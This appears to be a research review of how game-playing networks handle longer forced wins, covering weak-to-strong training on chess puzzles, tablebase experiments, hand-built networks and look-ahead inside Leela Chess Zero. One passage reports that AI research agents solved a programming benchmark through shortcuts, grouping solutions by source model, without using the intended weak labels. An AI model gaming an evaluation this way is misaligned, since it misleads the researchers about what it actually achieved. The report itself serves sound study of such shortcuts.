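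A model trained on a few thousand easy puzzles may already have most of the ability that the training appears to teach. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, tested this with chess models that they trained themselves. They gave one model complete games as input but never trained it to predict the reply to a check. When in check, the model put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check. Among legal replies, however, its top choice was the move actually played 64% of the time, compared with 68% for a normally trained model and 30% by chance.

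When Marosi and Antal trained the model on replies to check, it moved a third of its probability away from moves that ignored the check. This took less than 1% of the data that a new model needed to learn the skill, and it didn't change how the model ranked the legal replies. The training had mostly taught the model which moves were allowed, while its ability to choose among them came from earlier training. Replying to a check is much simpler than finding a long mate, but fine-tuning on easy puzzles could work the same way.

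*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a theoretical version of this explanation. In its simplified model, pretraining has already given the student a hard skill that many tasks share, and the weak labels teach only an easier, task-specific part. The student then outperforms a teacher that lacks the hard skill.

For chess, that skill could be a large stock of patterns. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports that language models play decently in positions like those they probably saw in training, but that models without a reasoning step choose moves at random in very unfamiliar positions. In *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026), a 25-million-parameter model trained only to solve chess puzzles beat larger open chess-trained language models on beginner puzzles.

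Burns and colleagues show that students don't always need this kind of leakage to recover part of the gap. The image-classification students above had learned from unlabelled pictures and still recovered 42% to 58% of it. There is no equivalent result for chess. An experimenter could get one by pretraining the models on games between players who move at random, which would teach the rules and the notation but few good moves.

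### Choosing which weak labels to trust

Later weak-to-strong work has mostly used other tasks. EleutherAI's *weak to strong*, for instance, found the effect with openly available models on 21 language datasets. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, returned to Lichess puzzles and tried to discard incorrect weak labels.

Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the labels in which the weak model was most confident, and found that this helped only when the labels were very bad. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead train a small network, the trust function, on puzzles with known answers. Once the weak model has written its move, the trust function uses the model's internal activity to estimate the probability that the move is correct. The student then trains on the 50,000 puzzles whose labels have the highest estimated probabilities.

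The weak teachers were the smallest models in two families, OLMo2 and Qwen3. The puzzles described the position as a list of pieces and squares, and without fine-tuning every model scored zero, often because it failed to write a valid move. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore gave the teachers brief training on 10,000 puzzles first. The table shows accuracy on the test puzzles, with PGR calculated from it:

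| Student | Teacher | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels | PGR, random | PGR, trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 28.5% | 37.0% | 41.2% | 52.9% | 35% | 52% |
| OLMo2-13B | 28.5% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% | 38% | 50% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.9% | 22.1% | 25.4% | 23.0% | 94% | 115% |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.9% | 27.0% | 35.4% | 36.3% | 68% | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.9% | 33.7% | 38.0% | 37.0% | 89% | 103% |
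| Qwen3-14B | 6.9% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% | 95% | 113% |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead report recovery, which is measured from the student's score before fine-tuning rather than from the teacher's score. Since the student starts at zero here, recovery is its accuracy divided by the ceiling, the accuracy with correct labels. Recovery with trusted labels is 76% for OLMo2-13B, although these labels close only half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

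It's hard to see how the Qwen3 14B student could solve 38% of the puzzles when only 7% of its training labels were right. The trust function's error also suggests that more of the labels were correct. Its mean squared error on the validation puzzles was 0.113. If only 6.9% of the teacher's moves there were right, giving every move a 6.9% chance would produce an error of 0.064, and a well-calibrated function should do no worse. Either the teacher was better on those puzzles than on the test, or the validation set contained an unusually large share of correct moves. The raw accuracies are therefore safer to use than the Qwen3 PGRs.

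Students trained on trusted labels sometimes beat students trained on correct ones, partly because the two groups saw different puzzles. The trust function tends to select lower-rated puzzles, where the teacher is more often right. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the trusted puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the recorded solutions, the 14B student scored 43.6%, almost as much as with the teacher's moves. Training on random puzzles with correct labels gave 39.9%, so most of the trusted-label student's advantage came from the choice of puzzles.

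Lower ratings alone don't explain this result, so it may not be easy-to-hard generalization. Training on random puzzles with the same spread of ratings and weak labels of ordinary quality helped the 1.7B and 4B students, but the 14B student scored 35.9%, slightly below its score with ordinary random puzzles. The main results also give a single accuracy for test puzzles of all ratings, so the extra successes could all be on easy ones.

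About 5% of the trusted moves differ from the recorded solution and so count as errors, but some of these are probably correct. Stockfish often rated the teacher's move higher than the recorded one. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also report that 66.1% of retained moves lead to a winning mate, so some of the mismatches may be other mates in one.

They also repeated the bootstrapping experiment, using each student as the next teacher. This raised the 14B student from 44.1% to 48.2% with the filter, but only from 38.1% to 39.1% without it. The unfiltered gain is much smaller than the one Burns and colleagues describe, but the largest model here is about 23 times the size of the smallest, so the intermediate steps had no enormous gap to bridge.

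The method also needs correct answers. In the chess experiments that tested its design, the trust function learned from up to 50,000 labelled puzzles, as many as the students used. The labelled, unlabelled and test puzzles all come from the same distribution, so the test puzzles are no deeper than the training puzzles.

### Weak labels with a harder test

None of these chess experiments combines weak labels with a depth or rating split. Work on mathematics and programming comes closer. *Guiding Through Complexity* (2024) varies the difficulty of the mathematics training problems and the error rate of their labels, and measures performance on hard problems.

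In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used AI agents to search for better ways to train on weak labels. In their programming task, models judge whether code is correct. The training problems are easy to medium, and one of the two test sets contains only harder problems. The agents found their best method on a different task, judging chat answers, where it reached a PGR of 97%, compared with 23% for the best method that two of the researchers had tuned by hand. The agents' best method also worked on the programming task, but another of their methods failed there.

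However, the agents also found ways to solve the programming task without using the weak labels or the strong model's abilities. For example, they could group solutions by the model that wrote them, which helped because some models were right more often than others. Harder test problems alone don't rule out shortcuts like this.

A chess version would need four large networks with the same design and no earlier chess training. Two would learn only from mates in one and two, one with correct labels and the other with a weak network's labels. The other two would learn from mates of all lengths, again one with correct labels and one with the weak network's. All four would then be tested on mates in four or more, of which Lichess has nearly 32,000. Comparing the two networks trained with correct labels would show how much performance is lost by training only on short mates. Comparing the two trained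 on short mates would show how much more is lost because of label errors.

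## Networks trained on tablebase labels

Tablebase labels contain no errors, unlike the weak models' labels in the last section, and they make it easy to split positions by depth. However, a search found no experiments that train a network on shallow tablebase positions and test it on deeper ones. The closest studies mix all depths in training, split positions by the number of pieces, or test networks that learned in some other way. They still provide indirect evidence about whether playing long wins requires look-ahead, stored answers or only a few good rules.

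### Learning one depth at a time

Some early machine-learning research treated each depth separately. Around 1980, Ross Quinlan built decision trees, which classify a position by a series of questions about it, for the endgame of king and rook against king and knight. One task was to recognize positions that the side with the knight loses within two plies, and a harder one was to recognize losses within three. Quinlan wrote the questions by hand, so much of the chess knowledge came from him rather than the data.

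Michael Bain and Stephen Muggleton later studied king and rook against king using inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. They too learned rules depth by depth. In *Classification of the Chess Endgame problem*, Fayed (2021) reports an accuracy of 16% for Bain's rules over the whole king-and-rook dataset. Always answering "fourteen", the most common label, would score about the same. If the rules covered only some depths, a low total is unsurprising and may not reflect their accuracy at those depths.

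In this approach, the training examples for each depth come from that depth. A decision tree that recognizes losses in two plies perfectly cannot classify losses in three until someone supplies new examples, and perhaps new questions about the position.

### Random splits

Fayed trained several kinds of classifier to predict the eighteen labels of the king-and-rook dataset. The best neural network, which had three hidden layers of 1,000 units, took 13 hours to train and gave exactly the right label for 85% of test positions. A decision forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 79% in a few minutes, and logistic regression reached 32%.

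Fayed doesn't describe how the test positions were chosen or give accuracy by depth. But the training set must have included long wins, because a classifier trained only on wins of up to eight moves would get almost all the longer ones wrong, and those make up 76% of the dataset.

(Fayed also lists an "average accuracy" of 98%. This averages the results of eighteen yes-or-no questions, such as whether the label is "fourteen", and "no" is usually the right answer to each. Logistic regression scores 92% on this measure despite getting the depth wrong two times out of three.)

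A random split mainly tests interpolation between known examples. If 70% of the king-and-rook positions go into training, the training set will include about 3,200 of the 4,553 positions at depth 14. A test position at this depth will often differ from one of these only by a short move of one piece, and the two may well share a label. The task can still be hard, since moving the rook one square can turn a win into a draw, but the network is never tested on a win longer than those in its training set.

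*Deep Dive on Checkers Endgame Data* (Wang, 2023) describes a much larger random-split experiment, using the endgame databases of Chinook, the program used to solve checkers. The labels were win, loss or draw, with no distances. A convolutional network trained on 202 million positions with two to seven pieces classified 95.46% of the test positions correctly. When trained on a thousandth as many positions (202,229), it scored 90.79%.

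The second result suggests that the network learned broader patterns rather than just copying the answers of near neighbours, because it had far fewer neighbours to copy from. These patterns could be as simple as counting pieces, though, and a test set drawn from the same databases can't show whether they hold for longer wins.

Wang also combined the network with a one-ply search. The program tries every legal move and calls the original position a win if the network classifies any resulting position as lost for the opponent. This applies one step of the recursion for forced wins outside the network. The search raised accuracy from 90.79% to 93.40% for the network with the least training data, but lowered it from 95.46% to 93.30% for the best network.

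Wang suggests that the best network had adapted too closely to the mix of positions in its training data, which differs from the mix that arises after a move. Another likely factor is that one false "loss" among a dozen replies is enough to make a draw look like a win.

### From fewer pieces to more

Wang's next experiment required some extrapolation. One network trained only on four-piece positions and took its test on six-piece positions, and another went from five pieces to seven. (Wang kept odd and even numbers apart because with an odd number of pieces one side always has more than the other.)

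| Training | Test | Network alone | With one-ply search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, 2 to 7 pieces | Same mix | 95.46% | 93.30% |
| 4 pieces | 6 pieces | 82.68% | 83.28% |
| 5 pieces | 7 pieces | 82.93% | 80.56% |

The network's 83% accuracy on larger endgames hides its poor performance on draws. Trained on five-piece endgames and tested on seven-piece ones, it recognized 98% of wins and 92% of losses, but only 21% of draws. These figures imply that about 17% of the test positions are draws, so a rule that never predicted a draw could score up to 83%. All the seven-piece test positions have four pieces against three, so the network may have done little more than identify the side with the extra piece.

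This explanation works less well for the step from four pieces to six, where the network recognized 74% of draws. Its main weakness was lost positions, 29% of which it called draws.

Wang also trained a network on two- to five-piece positions and then retrained only its final classifier on seven-piece ones. Accuracy on seven-piece positions rose from 80.22% to 94.88%, close to the 95.84% of a network trained entirely on them. The earlier layers had evidently learned features that were still useful with more pieces. As a control, Wang left the earlier layers at their random starting weights and trained only the classifier on seven-piece positions. This gave 90.32%, which was still higher than the 80.22% from the network trained only on two to five pieces.

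This experiment doesn't separate positions by length of win, and its databases don't record that length. Endgames with more pieces tend to have longer wins, but they also contain many short ones. The drop of about 12 points from the mixed test could come from longer wins, unfamiliar arrangements of pieces or a different proportion of draws.

### Networks written by hand

In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, Garrido Merchán had language models write every weight of a network from the rules of a game, with no training. Researchers can then ask separately whether a fixed network can contain a solution and whether that solution has a short description.

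The basic component is a unit that acts as a logical "and". If each of the inputs x_1 to x_k is 0 or 1, then

ReLU(x_1 + … + x_k − (k − 1))

equals 1 when all the inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. (ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.) Combinations of these units can detect, for example, that a rook has a clear path to a square. The network gives each possible move a score in which higher priorities carry vastly larger weights, so that an immediate mate outweighs everything else, and then plays the move with the highest score. Another unit responds only to one complete position and can override the general rules there. With one such unit for every position, the network becomes a lookup table.

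Claude Sonnet 5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote the main networks for the two chess endgames. For king and rook against king, the network's priorities were to mate at once, avoid stalemate, shrink the black king's space with the rook when this was safe, and otherwise bring the white king closer. Garrido Merchán checked both networks against independently computed tablebases, covering every legal position with White to move:

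| Measure | King and rook | King and queen |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses a legal move | 100% | 100% |
| Mates immediately where possible | 84.9% | 100% |
| Shortens the distance to mate | 7.0% | 39.1% |
| Mates in 3,000 full games | 0.6% | 9.1% |

The third measure is the strictest, because only the fastest winning moves shorten the distance to mate. Excluding mates in one, the rates are about 6% with the rook and 38% with the queen. In the full games, the opponent always chose the reply that was worst for the network. The rook network lost its rook for nothing in 58.5% of games, and most of the others ran past the limit of forty moves. The queen network never lost its queen, but in 91% of games it reached the move limit without giving mate.

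Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, then wrote two networks for each endgame from the same brief. Garrido Merchán tested whether each could force mate against every possible defence. The first networks used hand-derived positional rules and forced mate from 8.66% of positions with the rook and 29.16% with the queen. The second networks instead used exact distances to mate, which a program had computed beforehand by retrograde analysis. They forced mate from 100% of positions, in at most sixteen moves with the rook and ten with the queen.

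The rule-based rook network looks much stronger when tested against only one defender. It mated 61.79% of the time against a defender that followed the tablebase's best defence. That defence lasts longest against perfect play, but it isn't necessarily the best at exploiting a flawed opponent.

Both versions are fixed feed-forward networks with no search during play, so the type of network can't explain the difference between 8.66% and 100%. A fixed network can win from sixteen moves away as reliably as from one move away if it contains the answers. But someone had to solve the endgame first, and the stored distances don't help with any position outside the table.

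The rule-based network could force mate from at least 8,900 positions deeper than mate in two, since its 8.66% amounts to about 15,170 positions and there are only 6,188 mates in one or two. Garrido Merchán doesn't break the 8.66% down by depth.

### A short rule for a long win

Garrido Merchán concludes that compact hand-written networks of this kind fail when a win requires a plan of many moves. For king and rook against king, this is probably too pessimistic. Janičić, Marić and Maliković (2019), in *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures over Finite Domains*, give a strategy of seven rules and a computer-checked proof that it always wins. White uses the first rule that applies:

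1. Mate immediately.
2. Make a move that leads to mate on the next move.
3. Use the rook to reduce the rectangle in which the black king can move.
4. Bring the white king closer to a key square beside the rook.
5. Make a king move that keeps the rectangle as it is.
6. Place the rook next to the white king.
7. Move the rook to a safe place on the edge.

Most of the rules have extra conditions that prevent stalemate or the loss of the rook. The third rule covers 116,504 of the 175,168 positions. No rule requires looking more than three plies ahead, yet the strategy mates from every position in at most 33 moves.

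The hand-written networks also use a ranked list of rules that depend only on the current position. The second rule is the hardest to build in because it involves Black's replies, but it applies to only 4,676 positions, which a network could store if necessary. A much better rule-based network should therefore be possible with the same design. The low score of 8.66% seems to come from the particular rules the language model chose, rather than from a lack of good short rules for this endgame.

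The strategy also extrapolates to longer wins without deep search. Janičić and colleagues' proof covers every square board larger than three by three. On a larger board the black king can be further from the edge and the win can take longer, but the rules don't change. A network that learned a similar strategy from short wins could handle much longer ones.

The seven-rule strategy always wins, but it would score poorly on choosing the fastest move. With best play by both sides, the longest win on an ordinary board takes 16 moves, while the strategy can take up to 33. If a depth experiment scored only fastest moves, a perfect winning method could look like a failure, so the experiment should also include complete games against varied defences.

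Some other endgames also have short rules. Dou Shou Qi is a Chinese game in which animal pieces try to reach a den on the far side of the board. In *Endgame Analysis of Dou Shou Qi*, Van Rijn and Vis (2016) computed its endgames with up to four pieces and fitted decision trees to the two-piece ones. When the two pieces are equally strong and can't jump over water, the result depends mainly on which is closer to its goal and whether the distance between them is odd or even.

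Using a few such features, chosen by hand, van Rijn and Vis built decision trees that classified every two-piece position correctly, even though the longest win takes 34 moves. They fitted the trees to the complete tables, so they did not test them on unseen positions. Fitting the same trees only to short wins would be an easy way to test whether the same rule emerges.

### Nim and Connect Four

Claude Sonnet 5's Nim network applies the short rule described earlier, which adds the heap sizes in binary without carrying. For two binary digits a and b, the calculation is

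ReLU(a + b) − 2 · ReLU(a + b − 1)

which gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The finished network has 4,323 weights and no stored positions. It plays perfectly in all 512 arrangements of three heaps with up to seven objects each, however many moves the win takes.

Wythoff's game is a close relative of Nim with two heaps, in which a player may also take the same number from both. Its losing positions, which include heaps of 1 and 2, 3 and 5, and 4 and 7, also follow a formula, but this one is based on the golden ratio, an irrational number. Garrido Merchán argues that no network of fixed size built from these units can compute the formula exactly for unlimited heaps, so the network for this game stores the answers for heaps of up to seven. It is as accurate as the Nim network within that range but is no use for larger heaps.

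A short rule may also be hard to learn. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes an AlphaZero-style program that was trained to play Nim using a network, search and games against itself. (In an impartial game, both players always have the same moves available.) Changing the training settings did little to help. The winner depends on all the heaps together, so a small error or missing information can reverse the answer, and the program gets little useful feedback from positions it has only partly learned to evaluate. The study connects the problem to parity (whether a count is odd or even), which is notoriously hard for networks to learn, but it also finds difficulties beyond parity.

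Connect Four has no known short rule, but simple tactics are enough for most positions on a small board. On a board of four columns and five rows, where three in a row wins, Sonnet 5's rules were correct on 99.28% of the 104,399 unfinished positions. Storing answers for the other 751 made the network correct on every position.

The standard board is too large for this method, so that network relied on rules alone. It won more than 99% of its games against an opponent that moved at random, but lost all 800 against a program that searched four plies ahead. Opus 5's network did better, winning 33% of its games against a two-ply search and 27% against a four-ply search. These plies measure how far ahead the opponent searched, not the length of forced wins, but the results show how a few uncorrected mistakes can lose almost every game. On the small board, the rules get 0.72% of positions wrong,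 which might be enough for a good opponent to win if it could steer the game towards them.

### Leela Chess Zero against tablebases

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Its network learned from games the program played against itself, not from tablebase labels, so its training wasn't limited to short wins. Comparing its moves with a tablebase can show whether a strong network makes more mistakes as wins get longer, but not whether a network trained only on short wins can play longer ones.

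In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) tested a weak and a strong Leela network on endgames with three and four pieces, using every position where a wrong move could change the result. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so a slower win was acceptable. The weak network had received only 60 updates since starting from random play, while the strong one was among the best of its generation.

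Haque and colleagues ran the networks alone and with Monte Carlo tree search, in which each simulation explores one more line of play and the program averages the network's evaluations along the way. Haque (2021), a master's thesis on the same experiments, gives the number of mistakes for longer searches as well:

| Endgame | Positions | Weak, alone | Strong, alone | Strong, 400 simulations | Strong, 1,600 simulations |
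|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 20,884 | 423 | 52 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 13,227 | 196 | 26 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 4,011 | 46 | 1 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 3,075 | 36 | 6 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 252 | 0 | 0 |

In king and rook against king, the strong network made no mistakes, even without search, and the weak one made 69 in 24,692 positions. These results aren't comparable with the hand-written networks' low scores, because Leela only had to choose one move that kept the win, not finish the game.

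For queen against rook, Haque and colleagues plotted the error rate at each depth, measured in plies to mate. For a drawn position, depth means the longest loss that a wrong move would allow. The strong network alone had its highest error rates at depths with few positions in the tablebase, including some shallow ones, so its error rate did not rise steadily with depth. The other four-piece endgames followed the same pattern. With 400 simulations, errors occurred only at higher depths, but within that range the error rate had no simple relation to depth.

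This suggests that the performance of a network without search depends more on how familiar a kind of position is than on the length of the win. If so, a depth split would be especially hard for such a network, because its training would include no deep positions. But the number of positions in a tablebase may be a poor estimate of how often Leela met them in its own games. Haque and colleagues leave counting the positions in Leela's games to future work.

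One pawn ending shows how search can correct a misjudged long win without reaching checkmate, by finding later positions that the network judges correctly. White can win in 33 plies by advancing a pawn, but Leela's search at first chose a king move that only draws. After about 2,200 simulations, the search reached positions where both sides had promoted a pawn to a queen and White was clearly winning. The network rated these positions above 0.99, where 1 is a certain win, and by 2,700 simulations the program had switched to the pawn move.

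More search can also make the choice of move worse for a while. In a five-piece position with a win in 43 plies, the network without search chose a winning rook move. The search switched to a drawing move after 36 simulations and didn't settle on a winning one again until after 80,187 simulations.

Haque also tested a 1% sample of positions with king, queen and rook against king and queen, where wins can take up to 131 plies. Without search, the strong network made mistakes in 1.86% of these positions, compared with an average of 0.23% across the four-piece endgames. Adding a search of 1,600 simulations cut the five-piece error rate to 0.03%. The network's errors without search were again most common at rare depths, while the errors that remained after search tended to increase with depth.

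*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023), a follow-up, compares the two programs' networks on other endgames but doesn't report errors by depth. With five pieces on the board, both networks erred most often in winning positions when White had a bishop and knight against a pawn (4.3% for Stockfish and 3.4% for Leela). Mating with a bishop and knight takes much longer than with a queen or rook, so depth may partly explain this. But the pieces also move differently, and this comparison can't separate the two effects.

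Haque separately examined the longest win in the five-piece endgame, a mate in 66. Leela's network chose a winning first move without search. White's king was in check and had only four legal moves, two of which win, so a random choice would have been right half the time.

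## How chess networks trained on mixed depths fare as depth grows

Strong chess networks train on positions from whole games, so their training mixes short wins with long ones. Testing these networks shows how long a win a network can find in one pass, but not whether a network trained only on short wins could find longer ones. The tests still help in planning a depth experiment, because a network that can't find five-move wins after training on wins of every length is unlikely to find them after training only on short ones.

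### Solving puzzles without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on positions from 10 million Lichess games. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position to estimate the player's chance of winning, which gave 15.3 billion labels. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

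The main test used 10,000 Lichess puzzles rated from 399 to 2,867. Only 1.33% of the puzzles had starting positions that also appeared in the training data. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move was right. The comparison included Leela Chess Zero and Google DeepMind's AlphaZero.

| Program | Search during play | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | None | 88.9% |
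| Transformer, 270 million parameters | None | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy output | None | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value output | One ply | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, full program | 400 simulations | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy output | None | 88.6% |
| Leela, value output | One ply | 95.9% |
| Leela, full program | 400 simulations | 99.6% |

The policy output gives every legal move a probability in a single pass. The value output estimates who is winning, and the program applies it to the position after each legal move, which adds one ply of look-ahead outside the network. Therefore, only the policy rows measure what one pass can do. Lc0 (2024), the Leela project's own comparison, estimates that using the value output typically adds about 150 rating points on puzzles.

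These comparisons group puzzles by rating, not by length. In the graph by Ruoss and colleagues, Stockfish does best at every difficulty level, followed by Leela, AlphaZero and the large transformer. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) gave the same 10,000 puzzles to Leela's policy network and found that accuracy fell consistently as ratings rose. Longer solutions may account for some of this decline, especially since the network had to get the whole line right.

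In the Ruoss experiment, whenever Stockfish found a forced mate, the training label was a 100% chance of winning, whether the mate took two moves or twenty. In one game, the 9-million-parameter network had a mate in three but played a move that led to a mate in five, because both moves were in its highest category. A network like this can throw away a win by switching between winning plans. For games on Lichess, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves whenever both the network and Stockfish rated all five above 99%.

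With the number of parameters held fixed, accuracy on 1,000 puzzles was 79.5% with eight layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. If each extra layer added a ply of useful look-ahead, the deepest network should have had an advantage, at least on long puzzles. But the deeper networks were also narrower, and most Lichess puzzles are short, so these results are only weak evidence about how far ahead a network can look.

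### Finding a later move inside the network

A network can choose the right first move because it has worked out what follows, or because similar moves often win. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tried to tell these two explanations apart by examining Leela's policy network during a single pass. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. At every layer, it has a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares.

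They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles whose solutions have at least three plies, and kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

- A much smaller network gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10%.
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The small network gave the opponent's first reply at least 50%, so that the line was fairly predictable.

About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White mates with a rook on h4. This is a mate in two. (Jenner and colleagues call each ply a "move", so their "third move" is the solver's second.)

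If Leela takes the rook move into account when it chooses the knight move, its activations on h4 should affect that choice. Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching:

1. They changed the position slightly, for example by adding a pawn, so that the original first move was no longer good. They chose changes that greatly affected Leela's preference but hardly affected the small network's.
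2. They ran Leela on the changed position and saved its activations.
3. They ran Leela on the original position, but replaced the activations for one square at one layer with the saved ones.
4. They measured how much less likely Leela was to choose the correct first move.

They measured the drop in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. At layer 10, patching the square where the third ply lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Among the squares not directly involved in the change or in the solver's first two moves, the largest effect averaged 0.55, which would take 50% down to about 37%.

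They then looked for a route that carries information from the later move to the earlier one. A transformer moves information between squares through attention heads, each with 4,096 weights, one for every ordered pair of squares. In head L12H12, the weight carrying information from the third ply's square to the first ply's square was the largest in 29.8% of puzzles. Setting this one weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and typically had a much larger effect than removing the other 4,095 together. In most puzzles the effect was smaller than 1.5, so the network presumably has other routes.

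Finally, they trained a probe, a simple model that predicts a particular fact from the activations. Given the square of Leela's first move, the probe identified the square of the third ply 92% of the time. Its accuracy was only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights.

The random copy is a weak baseline, because any trained chess network should have information about checks and attacked squares that could make the next move much easier to guess. The patching results are stronger evidence because they show that the network uses the information, but a stored pattern might still explain some of them. For example, Leela could have learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 often works when a rook can reach h4, without working out the position after the capture.

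Another experiment makes this explanation less likely. Some of Leela's attention heads follow the way particular pieces move. Jenner and colleagues blocked information from leaving the third ply's square through the heads for the piece that would land there. If a rook was due on h4, for example, they blocked the rook heads. In puzzles with longer solutions, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases, whereas blocking heads for other pieces had little effect. Leela appears to use information about what the piece would do on its new square.

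The selection of puzzles makes look-ahead easier to find, and the effects may be weaker in ordinary positions. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the solver's first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. Only 47% of the original puzzles have this feature, and the effects were generally much weaker in puzzles that lack it.

### Where the signal fades

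In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh plies, which are the solver's third and fourth moves. Cruz reused the earlier puzzles for lines of up to five plies and selected another 2,200 puzzles with seven-ply lines.

Patching the fifth ply's square affected Leela's first move in most groups of puzzles, but by very different amounts. The effect was strong when the opponent captured the piece the solver had just moved and the solver then moved to a different square. It was very weak when the solver's fifth ply landed on the square the opponent had just moved to. The groups ranked in the same order for the third ply and, less clearly, for the seventh, and the attention head L12H12 carried information back from all three plies. This suggests that Leela uses some of the same mechanisms at different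 depths, as a network that repeated one look-ahead step would have to.

At the seventh ply, the effect of patching was small and varied between groups. In the group Cruz probed, accuracy was only slightly better than for the network with random weights. Cruz concludes the seventh ply is probably near the limit of Leela's look-ahead. A winning line of seven plies is a mate in four, about half the length 15 layers could reach if each handled one ply.

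The limit may be less sharp than it appears. Cruz had to relax the selection rules to find enough long puzzles, and dropped the requirement that the opponent's first reply be predictable. When the opponent has two equally good defences, Leela may be computing a different line from the recorded one. The recorded line's seventh ply would then be hard to find even if the network was looking that far ahead. The probe also had fewer training examples.

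The opponent's moves are less visible in these experiments than the solver's. The probes could often identify where the replies would land, but patching those squares had a strong direct effect only when the solver used the same square. In one group, the fourth ply, an opponent's move, was harder to read than the fifth, a solver's move. This fits better with Leela mainly representing the solver's plan, and encoding the replies less clearly because they are obvious, than with it working through the line in order and storing every move equally clearly.

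Cruz also looked for signs that Leela compares different lines. Of about 4 million puzzles, 609 met strict conditions, including a probability of at least 30% from Leela for each of two first moves. Disturbing the square of the third ply in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. This is evidence that Leela compares two of the solver's options, each with a continuation. These puzzles don't test whether it also compares the opponent's options, because Cruz chose lines where one reply was clearly the most likely.

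### Correct moves that later layers override

A network's final answer can be wrong even when an earlier layer had the right one. Sandmann and colleagues looked for such cases in the same Leela network using the logit lens technique. To see which move the network would play after a given layer, they switched off what the later layers add and sent the remaining activations to the output stage. In a tournament among these versions, the network cut off after 11 of its 15 layers was rated 1,082, the one cut off after 14 was rated 1,670, and the complete network was rated 2,268.

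The cut-off versions sometimes solved puzzles that the complete network failed, which Sandmann and colleagues call forgotten puzzles. To count as forgotten, a puzzle also had to be one where Leela gave each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. Using selection rules similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones, so more than a quarter of these difficult puzzles were forgotten.

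In one forgotten mate in two, an earlier layer ranked the correct first move highest, but the final output gave it a probability of only 5.8%. This fell to 1.0% when Sandmann and colleagues set the key weight in L12H12 to zero, so information from the mating move was still raising the first move's probability, but not enough for Leela to choose it.

About 46% of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, and roughly half of those, around 2,000, are mates in two. A mate in two is three plies long, well within the range where the earlier experiments found look-ahead, so depth probably doesn't explain these failures.

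Some forgotten puzzles must be due to chance, since with so many layers, one will occasionally rank the correct move first for no good reason. But the look-ahead experiments gave similar results on forgotten and solved puzzles, though the effects were somewhat smaller on forgotten ones. The probe identified the third ply in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first just before the last processing step.

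The look-ahead route through L12H12 only partly explains those correct moves. Sandmann and colleagues examined the forgotten puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead in the patching test and in which the right move still ranked first after the fourteenth layer. When they set the key weight to zero, the right move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. In the rest it stayed first, so other look-ahead routes or ordinary patterns must have been enough to support it.

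In 97% of forgotten puzzles, Leela's value output also rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move Leela chose. This is less direct evidence of what the network had computed, because the value output is calculated with the first move already on the board, which leaves one ply less to work out.

Sandmann and colleagues think a preference for safe play causes the override. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of them Leela played a quiet move instead. The later layers also put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. When the researchers adjusted the activations after the fourteenth layer to reduce the weight Leela gives those threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

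The same adjustment raised accuracy on the 10,000 general puzzles from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The adjusted network solved 519 puzzles that the original Leela had failed, and failed 129 that the original had solved. It solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. The adjustment may therefore do more than uncover answers that Leela had already found. Sacrifices often work in puzzles, so making a network more likely to play them should help with some puzzles anyway.

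By those percentages, Leela forgot about 450 of the 10,000 general puzzles, which is roughly 40% of all its failures. Counting every wrong answer as a failure to see far enough ahead would therefore seriously overstate how often Leela fails for that reason. Leela doesn't seem to have forgotten these puzzles because its training objective favoured the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues tested the forgotten puzzles with the search that generates Leela's training targets, and it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move.

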